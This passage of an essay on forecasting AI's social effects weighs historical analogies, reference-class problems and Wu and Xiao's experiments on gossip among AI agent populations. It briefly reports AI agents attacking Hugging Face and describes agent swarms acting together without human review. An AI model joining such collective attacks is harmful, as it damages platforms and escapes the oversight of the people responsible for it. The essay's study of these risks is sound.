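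Requiring at least three similarities makes it harder to be lazy, but an official could still list three irrelevant ones. The exercise is much stronger if the official also writes down what each feature did in the old case. For example, "both spread fast" would have to become "it spread before anyone could measure its effects", which someone can check.

There is some experimental evidence that such lists improve forecasts. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, had ended or would end, choosing from three to six possible outcomes. Some experts gave only their judgement. Others described similar past conflicts, listed similarities and differences, and rated how close each one was. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the closest conflict as the forecast.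 Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Forecasts based on the lists were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the expert had thought of at least two past conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one.

Part of that gain may come from the experts' knowledge rather than from the lists, because the researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random. More than half of the forecasts based on lists were still wrong. The disputes also had only a few possible outcomes, and nobody can reduce the effects of AI on a generation of schoolchildren to so few options.

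Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, object that people who call AI the new printing press rarely say which property of the press they mean. Their framework, designed for AI, makes such comparisons more specific by identifying where each technology acts, on what principle it works there, and by what mechanism. A library catalogue and a search engine both help people find information by pointing to a source, though their mechanisms differ. A chatbot also helps people find information, but it works on another principle because it composes an answer. A lesson about how people choose among search results may therefore not apply to chatbots.

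Qadri and colleagues also separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on what people do with it. Printing let people produce thousands of identical texts wherever they used it. It helped split the Catholic Church only because there were also translators and friendly princes. This distinction is useful for forecasting because structural consequences should carry over to any society that adopts the technology.

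The framework is harder to apply to AI. It classes the loss of a claim's source as structural, because a language model blends its sources before it answers. But developers can make a chatbot search the web and link to what it finds, which Qadri and colleagues accept as a partial remedy. Calling a consequence structural means predicting that no design change will remove it, and that prediction can be wrong. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute which consequences are structural.

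### A worked example: "AI is the new electricity"

In a 2017 talk, the computer scientist Andrew Ng called AI "the new electricity". The comparison is ambiguous because electricity raised productivity in more than one way. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the light bulb made work easier, but its direct effect on growth ended once every workplace had one. The dynamo's effect lasted longer because it led to new factory designs and further inventions. If the comparison is to factories, it could mean that AI will raise productivity greatly, but only after several decades.

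| Feature behind the old result | Present with AI? |
|---|---|
| Firms had to reorganise work to get the large gains | Yes |
| Old equipment was expensive to scrap | Much less |
| Few firms knew how to use the technology well | Yes, for now |
| Motors could not redesign a factory or do research | No: AI can do some of both |

The last row could reverse the result. Baily and colleagues compare AI with the microscope as well as the dynamo, because an invention that makes research more efficient can keep raising growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) presents the opposing argument that many earlier technologies also automated parts of research, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. Even without the last row, the forty-year delay is not fixed. According to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), computers raised productivity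 much faster than steam had. The analogy therefore supports a forecast that large gains will require reorganisation, but not a forecast of when they will come.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

All eight cases are well known because something dramatic happened, so they are not a random sample. Suppose that 10 of 100 new technologies do serious harm, and historians write about nine of those 10 and nine of the other 90. Someone who read only those 18 histories would conclude that half of new technologies do serious harm, when the true share is a tenth.

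The first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001, has this problem. All 14 of its case studies describe hazards that people were warned about but did not act on in time. The editors invited industry to suggest cases in which regulators had acted on a false alarm, but received no suitable examples.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner found 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. The four that qualified were mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. The swine flu programme shows that a false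 alarm can also do harm. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the vaccinations because doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease by mid-December, including six deaths.

Hansen and Tickner's count is too weak to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They classed 28 of the 88 risks as real and 32 as undecided. Another 24 did not count as false alarms for other reasons, for example because regulators had never acted or the critics had considered only one of several risks. If every undecided risk turns out to be real, 4 of the remaining 64 alarms were false, or 6%. If none does, 36 were false, or 56%. Neither figure is the share of false alarms among warnings in general, because the list began with cases that critics had already picked out.

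The definition also leaves out false alarms that did not lead to regulation, such as the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that some of the 28 "real" risks were never shown to be real. In his view, the criteria treated cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

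Starting from warnings is better than starting from outcomes. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur took 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, including those about DDT and fluoridated water, and used decades of hindsight to look for early signs that distinguished the true ones. Researchers could prepare for a similar study of AI by recording today's warnings, including those that seem silly.

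People who want to dismiss a warning can also choose cases selectively, often by pointing out that critics once feared writing, printing and the internet. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) recalls that Socrates, in one of Plato's dialogues, expected writing to make people forgetful. It treats the long run of such alarms as evidence against the present one, though not as proof, because earlier tools mostly left the reasoning to people. Even that evidence is weaker than it looks. Although civilisation survived writing, nobody measured memory before and after it spread, so we don't know whether Socrates was wrong.

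A single case is also weak evidence because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. The political scientist Alexander George warned that drawing lessons from one case is dangerous. Green and Armstrong describe an American decision to approve an oil refinery in Maine based on the record of a similar port at Milford Haven in Wales. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

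Eight cases are only slightly better than one as a basis for generalizing. Even if they were a random sample, a pattern that held in seven of them could hold in anywhere from 47% to nearly 100% of all cases, at the 95% confidence level.

### One nuclear history, opposite policies

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some adapt nuclear deterrence and propose that rival states threaten to sabotage one another's attempts to dominate through AI. Others study how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals, to work out when countries could cooperate on AI safety in the same way. Supporters of an international AI agency cite the standards and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, while critics cite its trouble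 with enforcement and add that software is harder to monitor than uranium.

People in this debate invoke the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, for different reasons. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that some want a large, coordinated effort, while others want strict control of information. The essay treats nuclear secrecy as a warning. When American journals began withholding papers on nuclear fission, Soviet physicists noticed the gap and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible.

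The essay describes a similar problem in the history of biotechnology. At the 1975 Asilomar meeting, biologists proposed limits on their own genetic experiments, and people often cite this as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. A citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then spent months on public hearings and demanded more than the federal rules required. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. This history can be used to support either self-regulation or public control, depending on whether the account stops at Asilomar or continues to Cambridge.

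Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategy, shows them what is unlikely to work for AI, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to use history to find options, but much weaker reasons to choose a particular one, since several incompatible options have been drawn from the same history.

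The disagreement is often about why the old policy succeeded or failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Some of the works Hatz reviewed conclude that the plan failed because it looked like an attempt to preserve America's lead, so a fairer plan for AI might succeed. Others also attribute the failure to the start of the Cold War, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, in which case fairness might not have been enough. Historians cannot test these causes separately because there was only one Baruch Plan. Anyone who proposes international control of AI based on this history should say which cause they think mattered most, so that others can check whether it is present now.

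## Arguments that a society without precedent cannot be predicted

An analogy needs a past case, and a society of AI agents would be the first of its kind. Four arguments, three of them older than AI agents, support the conclusion that nobody can predict what such a society would do. Each is partly right, but they rule out different grades of forecast, and none rules out all three grades.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

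Karl Popper made the best-known argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found laws of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, gives his outline. Its main steps are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
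3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's argument depends mainly on its second step, that future knowledge cannot be predicted. If someone in 1957 had known what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, and he extended this to whole societies (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). The argument applies strongly to AI agents, because their behaviour in 2035 will depend on training methods that nobody has discovered yet.

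Popper's argument rules out most long-range forecasts of detail, as well as unconditional forecasts of direction that a discovery could reverse. But Popper accepted conditional forecasts, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can leave out the "if" when they predict an eclipse because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Societies are neither isolated nor repetitive, so a forecaster can reasonably say that fast trading programs will sometimes crash a market if nothing can pause them, but not that a crash will come in March 2031.

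The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who reviewed Popper's book in *Historical Laws* (1959), thought Popper's conclusion was premature because the growth of knowledge has historical causes of its own. A forecaster who knows how much money laboratories are spending might predict that their models will improve without knowing which discoveries will improve them. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is an awkward case for Popper because it was accurate about AI technology but mostly wrong about the social effects. It doesn't refute the second step of Popper's argument, since Kokotajlo predicted what AI systems would be able to do and not the discoveries behind them, but those abilities may matter more than the discoveries for forecasting a society.

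Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. ChatGPT's weekly users multiplied by twelve between 2023 and September 2026, but they cannot do so again because the total would exceed the world's population.

### Lucas and the response to rules

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the way governments predicted the effects of new policies. They used statistical models fitted to past data. But the patterns in the data came from people who expected the old policy to continue. When the policy changes, people change their expectations and behaviour, and the old patterns may disappear. Suppose that

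unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

In a hypothetical country, inflation is usually 2%, as people expect, and unemployment is 6%. In a year when inflation unexpectedly reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 5%. A government that looks only at past data might therefore aim for 4% inflation every year. Workers and firms would soon expect 4%, unemployment would return to 6%, and the country would be left with higher inflation.

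Lucas's critique rules out forecasts of direction that extend an old pattern past a change in the rules, but it allows forecasts based on how people respond to rules. The prediction that unemployment will return to 6% is of the second kind, and Lucas wanted economists to make more forecasts like it.

AI agents also respond to rules, sometimes to ones that do not exist. The agents in OpenAI's July test spent days preparing for an inspection that nobody had planned, so a forecaster who knew only the real rules would have mispredicted their behavior. But a developer can test a new rule on agents before introducing it, which a central bank cannot do with a whole country. The test is useful only if agents behave the same way in it as in real use.

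People can also respond to the forecast itself. If a newspaper predicts that a bridge will be jammed, drivers may avoid it and prove the newspaper wrong. This seems to imply that no public forecast of behaviour can be reliable. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that it does not, and Herbert Simon, a political scientist who also helped to found AI research, made the same point about election forecasts. Suppose the newspaper predicts that *x*% of drivers will use the bridge, and the percentage who then use it is

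80 − 0.6*x*.

If a newspaper forecasts that 80% of drivers will take the bridge, only 32% do. If it forecasts 50%, exactly 50% do, so the published forecast is correct. Such a forecast always exists if drivers' response is continuous, meaning that it never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

Copies of one AI model could break that condition. Suppose every driver relies on an agent that chooses the bridge only if the forecast is below 50%. Every driver then takes the bridge when the forecast is below 50%, and none do otherwise, so no published number can come true. A forecaster could still warn that traffic will swing between extremes and suggest that the agents' makers make the agents less uniform.

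### One new thing, many reference classes

Every case belongs to many reference classes, which often have different base rates. The case itself doesn't show which class is right, so it seems that no single probability is correct. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it affects all the main accounts of what probability is, not only those that define it as a frequency.

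A rate estimated from past cases can depend heavily on which cases one counts. The history of nuclear power gives a rate of one accident in 1,900 reactor-years or one in 7,400, depending on which events and reactors are included. A society of AI agents could be grouped with automated markets, new media, general-purpose technologies or new forms of government.

This argument rules out a single precise probability, and it weakens forecasts of direction when plausible classes disagree. It has little force against forecasts of kind, because one relevant case is enough to show that something can happen. The problem applies equally to things with many precedents. An insurer can class an ordinary house as a brick house or as a house near a river, but can use thousands of past claims to find out which classes predict best. Nobody has such a record for agent societies, so the problem is harder to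 solve there.

Some decisions can be made without settling which reference class is right. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 5%, 20% or 60%, depending on the reference class, and a safeguard would prevent a loss of $50 million. If the safeguard costs $1 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance of failure is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%, which is true for all three classes. If it costs $15 million, the chance has to be above 30%, so the decision depends on which class is used.

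### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved group

The fourth argument is specifically about AI agents. Ben Bariach, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute begin their essay with a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back. The other ten carry on and come home with a catch, which raises the question of how many captains will turn back next time.

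Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that AI agents will face similar temptations without the fines and reputations that restrain captains. As in the flash crash, a group may behave badly even if each member behaves well, and no real environment will contain only well-behaved agents. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations in which aligning each agent separately (making it act in accordance with human values) does not make the group's behaviour predictable.

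The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much a group's behavior can depend on small differences between its members. In his model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have done so. Suppose ten captains always ignore the warning. Each of the other 90 ignores it too if enough boats went fishing last time, and the number required rises one boat at a time, from 10 for the most tempted captain to 99 for the least. Eleven boats go fishing at the second warning, 12 at the third, and all 100 by the ninety-first. But if the most tempted captain needs to see 11 boats instead of 10, all 90 heed every warning, even though interviews with the captains would reveal almost no difference between the two fleets.

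Tests of single agents therefore cannot support a forecast of detail for the group, and often cannot support even a forecast of direction. The group can still be predictable, because researchers can study groups as well as individuals. Anyone who knew all the captains' thresholds could have worked out what both fleets would do, and that deterring one captain would be enough to stop the first fleet's slide. The essay's own warning, that restraint will decline wherever it puts agents at a disadvantage and nobody enforces it, is also a forecast of direction.

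A fleet of copies would be less varied, but its behavior would change more abruptly. If all 90 captains had a threshold of 10, they would all go fishing at the second warning, whereas with a threshold of 11 none of them ever would.

In *AI: the swarm is here* (August 2026), Andrea Baronchelli, one of the researchers behind the naming game, argues that the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed an objective, useful abilities, weaknesses they could exploit and a way to share information, but no mysterious collective mind. He drew up this list after the attack, so it has not yet been tested as a prediction. But a developer who finds all four conditions in a new system has good reason to expect the same kind of trouble.

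### Large models as cultural and social technologies

Some scholars reject the premise that AI has no precedent. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. All of these help people to use what others know, and markets and bureaucracies do so by leaving out most of the detail. A buyer needs to know only the price, which summarises a vast amount of information about supply and demand. A language model likewise condenses an enormous body of text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters helped to train it.

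The choice of reference class matters because Farrell and colleagues expect the effects of such technologies to differ markedly from those of steam or electricity. Summaries will probably hide things that matter. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks concentrated on a few economic measures and paid little attention to the housing market. Summaries can also favour some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let merchants buy grain without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with bad so that it just qualified for a higher grade, and farmers found it hard to explain how they were losing money.

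These forecasts help identify the kind of change to expect, but the comparison is less helpful for predicting its direction. Farrell and colleagues ask whether large models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented, and note that earlier thinkers disagreed in a similar way about markets and bureaucracies. Max Weber feared uniformity, while John Stuart Mill thought trade would expose people to other ways of life. Large models might make culture more uniform because they are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, but developers could also design systems in which models with different perspectives debate one another. Not every new cultural technology transforms society, and Farrell and colleagues give Wikipedia as an example of one that may have only limited effects.

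One objection to comparing large models with markets and bureaucracies is that markets and bureaucracies run on people. A clerk needs several minutes to process a form, nobody can make a thousand copies of a good clerk overnight, and a corrupt clerk can go to prison. Farrell and colleagues accept part of this. They argue that cultural technologies work only because people can revise their beliefs and invent new goals. In their view, large models are not agents of this kind and will not become so through training with more data and computing power.

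The objection has little force when a person asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it and decides what to do with it, because that person still works at human speed and remains responsible for the result. The objection is much stronger for AI agents. The computer scientist Cal Newport explains the difference between a model and an agent in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* An agent is a program that prompts a model for the next step, carries it out, adds the result to a new prompt and repeats. The model still only produces text, but the program can act on that text without anyone reading it first. Farrell and colleagues could therefore be right about models and still say little about agents.

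Farrell and colleagues' view of what AI systems can do also looks dated. They said that current systems were far from having abilities such as revising a belief in light of evidence, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents largely gave up their theory that they were running out of memory after other agents reported evidence against it.

The point about punishment is only partly right. Courts already punish collective bodies, and the philosopher Christian List, interviewed in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (2026), argues that firms and states are best understood as agents with their own goals. But fining a firm works because people in it stand to lose money. An AI agent has nothing comparable to lose, so any penalty has to fall on its owner, which is difficult when the harm results from dealings among agents with many different owners. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli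 (2026) expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. Like Farrell and colleagues, he looks to markets as a precedent because they divide power among institutions. For example, an exchange can stop trading while a regulator investigates and a court awards damages.

### No precedent for the whole, or for any part

A society of AI agents has no precedent as a whole, but that alone doesn't make it unpredictable. Poland's 1990 reforms had no precedent either, and economists still correctly expected a recession and a jump in prices. Moreover, some parts of an agent society do have precedents.

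There is a precedent even for programs that spread by copying themselves. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, according to *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026). Many of them failed under the load, and some institutions disconnected from the internet for days. The table compares the worm with other partial precedents.

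| Feature of an AI agent society | Partial precedent | What the precedent lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Acts faster than people can follow | Trading programs | Actions other than trading |
| Can grow by copying | The Morris worm | The ability to change its methods |
| May pursue goals as a group | Firms and states | Members that anyone can copy |
| Reorganises human knowledge | Print, markets and bureaucracies | The ability to act without people |
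| Starts with weak enforcement | Russia in the 1990s | Participants with nothing of their own to lose |

The third column shows why the parts cannot simply be added together. Administrators could stop the Morris worm by repairing the weaknesses it used, because it could not look for others. A human intruder can look for others but cannot make 6,000 copies of himself in a day. A program that could do both might keep spreading after each repair, so a forecast based on either case alone would be too optimistic.

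Forecasts of what kinds of events can happen are least affected by this difficulty. If fast programs can crash a market and copied programs can overload a network, a population of fast, copied agents can probably do both. Historical rates are a much less reliable guide, because each depended on limits that the new combination may remove. An agent society could also produce something that none of the partial precedents suggests, as Russia's transition from central planning did when death rates rose.

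### Small, reversible steps

Popper's answer to uncertainty was piecemeal reform, in which a government changes one institution at a time. Van de Poel and the gradualists later borrowed this idea. If a government changes many institutions at once, it cannot tell which change caused which effect. Large reforms also have more unexpected consequences, and planners end up improvising, which Popper called "unplanned planning".

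Popper's method still requires forecasts. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*, he describes a reformer "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved", which is impossible if nobody wrote down what they expected. A forecast of direction is usually enough. Officials who expect a change to shorten waiting times can learn from seeing them lengthen, even if nobody predicted the size of the effect.

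Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion from the way officials work. In *The science of "muddling through"* (1959), he imagined an administrator making policy on inflation. The administrator could try to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices, but this would take an enormous amount of work. The administrator could instead aim mainly to keep prices level and compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, whose effects are partly known.

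A simple calculation shows the value of a reversible trial. Suppose a city could let AI agents process all its housing applications, with equal chances of saving or losing $10 million a year. A permanent switch is worth nothing on average. If the city instead tries the agents on a tenth of applications for a year, it gains or loses $1 million. It then extends the system if it worked and drops it if it didn't, which is worth an average of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million in every later year. That benefit depends entirely on the city being able to stop. American high-rise public housing was expensive to reverse. Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO* notes that the federal government spent billions building it and, a few decades later, billions more tearing it down.

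But the city's trial would be much less useful if the harm took five years to appear, which is the control dilemma again. The trial could also become irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. If the city extends the system by a tenth each year and lets its housing officers go, each step looks small, but after several years nobody is left who can do the work by hand. Even Popper found it hard to say which steps were small. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main works on politics.

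Other changes cannot be made in small steps. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night in September 1967, because a gradual switch would have caused head-on collisions. Common standards for how AI agents identify themselves might also have to change everywhere at once. Small steps can also miss good policies that are very different from current ones. Lindblom conceded this shortcoming, according to Harding University's *Incrementalism and Implementation*. Jonathan Bendor, a political scientist at Stanford, concludes in *Incrementalism: Dead yet Flourishing* that Lindblom's doubts about comprehensive planning have held up well. Lindblom's alternative, incrementalism, has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, although people still use many of its techniques.

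Competition and catastrophe are more serious problems for AI. A company that releases agents slowly may lose customers to one that does not, just as the captains who turned back lost their catch. Trial and error also works only if people can recover from the error, so it is not a way to learn about failures that could cause irreversible damage the first time they happen.

Thresholds can make even a careful trial misleading. If only nine boats in Granovetter's fleet ignored the first warning, nobody would follow them, and an observer might conclude that the fleet was stable, although a tenth boat would lead others to follow. A city that tries AI agents on a tenth of its applications could be misled in the same way, because applicants may start using their own agents only when the system covers everyone. Developers and regulators therefore need some idea of how an agent population changes as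 it grows before they rely on small steps.

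## Tests of how far AI agent populations can be predicted

Researchers have recently tested predictions of how a population of AI agents will behave as it grows. To judge the results fairly, readers need to know how well anyone can predict human societies. Two large experiments with people suggest that this depends on what is being predicted.

### Songs in parallel worlds

History can't be rerun to check whether a hit song was bound to succeed. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) approximated a rerun by having eight separate groups choose from the same songs. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, who could listen to, rate and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where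 they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average gap between its shares of downloads in each pair of worlds. Suppose a song gets 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 8% in a third. The gaps are 3, 3 and 6 percentage points, so its score is the average, 4. When people could see what others had chosen, scores were higher and the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of placing them randomly in a grid.

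The researchers measured each song's quality by the choices of people who saw no download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A forecaster could have predicted that a stronger signal about other people's choices would make success more unequal, but no amount of knowledge about the songs or the listeners would have revealed which song would win in a given world. The researchers suspect that this is why experts are so bad at picking hits. They expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where there is also advertising.

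### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

Salganik later helped to organise the Fragile Families Challenge, a test of predictions about individual lives. It used data from a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that 160 teams took part. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine, including interviews with parents and teachers. For half of the families, they could also see six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

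The organisers scored each team by

*R*² = 1 − (squared errors of the team's predictions) ÷ (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.19, the typical error is only a tenth smaller than from guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9. If guessing the average typically misses a child's grades by 0.70 points, the best model typically misses by 0.63.

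A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so a cleverer method would probably not have helped much. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview about the results that he had been "really, really surprised".

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). Some of what the models missed happened after the survey had ended. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy whose predicted grade average was 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement, where he also played video games. In other families the cause already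 existed, but the survey had not asked about it. One girl got to school regularly because an elderly neighbour got her ready each morning.

Asking more questions would reveal more such causes, but it would also make the models harder to train, because each new variable leaves fewer families in the data that resemble any given child's. Lundberg and colleagues therefore doubt that more data and better algorithms will make such predictions accurate.

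These results are about single songs and single families. A group can be easier to predict than its members, as Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. Interactions can make the response to any one event unpredictable even when responses follow a regular pattern overall. It may likewise be possible to predict whether a rumour will spread among AI agents without knowing which agent will start it.

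### When gossip stops working

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, tried to predict such patterns before running a large population. They asked whether a practice that works in a small group, such as gossip about cheats, still works in a big one. Their method looks at every pathway by which information can reach an agent's decision, and adds up the results:

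effect = (exposure × response for pathway 1) + (exposure × response for pathway 2) + … + interactions.

Exposure is the share of decisions that the information reaches, and response is how much it changes those decisions. Researchers can often calculate exposure from the program's code, and they can measure responses by testing one agent at a time. The last term covers pathways that strengthen or weaken one another. If a pathway's response is unknown, the method gives no forecast for the whole group.

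Wu and Xiao first tried this on simple programs with fixed rules. In each round, agents decided whether to give something to a partner. If its partner refused, an agent told four others, chosen at random, who then became less willing to give to that partner. On average, agents gave 65% of the time if they had heard nothing bad about their partner and 13% if they had, so the response was −0.52. The table shows this response multiplied by the exposure that Wu and Xiao measured.

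| Population | Exposure | Exposure × response | Measured effect on giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents with private gossip | 0.75 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1,000 agents with private gossip | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Agents with a public record of refusals | 0.93 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

Gossip reached three quarters of decisions in the group of 10 but only about one in 77 in the group of 1,000, so cheats in the larger group went almost unpunished. A public record that every agent could see kept exposure near 0.93 as the population grew. The agents' rules were the same in all three cases.

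Wu and Xiao also derived a formula for the size at which gossip fails. In a large group,

exposure ≈ *k* × *f* × *t* ÷ (*N* − 1),

where *k* is how often an agent refuses to give, *f* is how many others hear about each refusal, *t* is how many rounds they remember it and *N* is the number of agents. Here *k* is 0.35, *f* is 4 and *t* is 10, which multiply to 14. For 1,000 agents the formula gives 14 ÷ 999 = 0.014, close to the measured 0.013. It does not work for 10 agents, where it gives an exposure above 1.

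If gossip is too weak to matter once it reaches fewer than 20% of decisions, it fails when *N* − 1 exceeds 14 ÷ 0.2 = 70, or at about 71 agents. If each victim told eight others instead of four, gossip would work up to about 141 agents, and doubling the agents' memory would have the same effect. Wu and Xiao confirmed this in simulations. Gossip failed at about 63 agents both when six others heard each report and remembered it for ten rounds, and when three others remembered it for twenty. Agents in these simulations could remember any number of reports, and the population size at which gossip failed was proportional to the number of agents who heard each report times the number of rounds they remembered it.

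Because the programs follow fixed rules, this success mainly shows that Wu and Xiao understood them correctly. The same is true of their test on a library of game-playing programs that other people wrote, where all twenty predictions were exactly right. The result is still useful to designers of agent systems. Private warnings about a dishonest agent may work well in a trial with 50 agents and fail with 5,000, even if every agent behaves just as it did in the trial.

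### How language models respond to gossip

Wu and Xiao measured how language models respond, because nobody can read this from their code. They described a game in which giving up one credit earns the partner three, and asked the model for a single decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave when told nothing about its partner, and never gave after a report that this partner had refused someone earlier. It still always gave when a similar report was about somebody else. Five of the six model set-ups showed this pattern, though one did so only partly.

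The wording of the reports mattered. When a report gave only the number of complaints, the size of the group had no detectable effect. When it added a percentage, such as "3 of the 1000 participants (0.3%)", DeepSeek's reasoning model became more forgiving as the percentage fell. Wu and Xiao had written down predictions for this case before running the test.

| Size of group | Share complaining (3 people) | Predicted rate of giving | Observed rate |
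|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5% | At most 20% | 0% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 20–60% | 50% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 48–88% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | At least 80% | 88% |

All four predictions were right, although the middle two allowed a 40-point range and so were not very demanding. In practice, a developer who adds percentages to a reputation system could unintentionally weaken it in large populations.

Wu and Xiao then put language models into a group with one agent programmed to cheat. Gossip led agents to refuse ten times in a group of 8, but it did not affect any of 945 decisions in a group of 64. Apart from the last round, adding up the pathways gave exactly the right effect for both groups, though this was easy for the larger group because there were no effects to add up.

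### Predictions that failed

Wu and Xiao also list twelve tests that failed, were inconclusive or turned out to have poor criteria. One was the first test of the gossip formula. Doubling reach times lifetime should have doubled the size at which gossip failed, but it raised that size by only about 19%. In this version, each agent could remember only 20 reports, so new reports probably pushed out old ones. They estimate the true lifetime of a report as

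1 ÷ (1/*t* + *a*/*M*),

where *a* is the number of reports an agent receives per round and *M* is the number it can hold. With *t* = 10, *a* = 1.4 and *M* = 20, a report lasts about 6 rounds instead of 10. Telling more agents then brings a smaller gain, because it also fills their memories faster.

The formula worked after Wu and Xiao removed the memory limit, but they changed their definition of failure at the same time, so they cannot be sure which change made the difference. When they applied the method to another team's model with limited memory, they correctly predicted the general pattern, but the true size at failure was two to two and a half times their estimate. Real AI agents also have limited memory, so these less accurate results may be a better guide to practice than the successful test.

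Wu and Xiao's prediction about Claude Sonnet 5 failed too, missing all four of its criteria. They expected that group size would not affect the model's behavior even when the report included a percentage. In later tests, the model gave almost every time when 12.5% of the group had complained about its partner, but never when 62.5% had.

The most worrying failure for forecasters was in a simple baseline, the rate at which one model gave to a partner it knew nothing about. This rate rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed. If agents never give after hearing bad gossip, the effect of that gossip would have changed from −0.6 to −0.93, and a forecast based on the earlier rate would have been too small by more than a third. The direction of the effect stayed the same, and Wu and Xiao found in general that directions were more stable than amounts, though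 not always. Their evidence comes from one kind of game, and they recorded their predictions themselves rather than registering them with an independent registry.

### Scoring a forecast from February 2025

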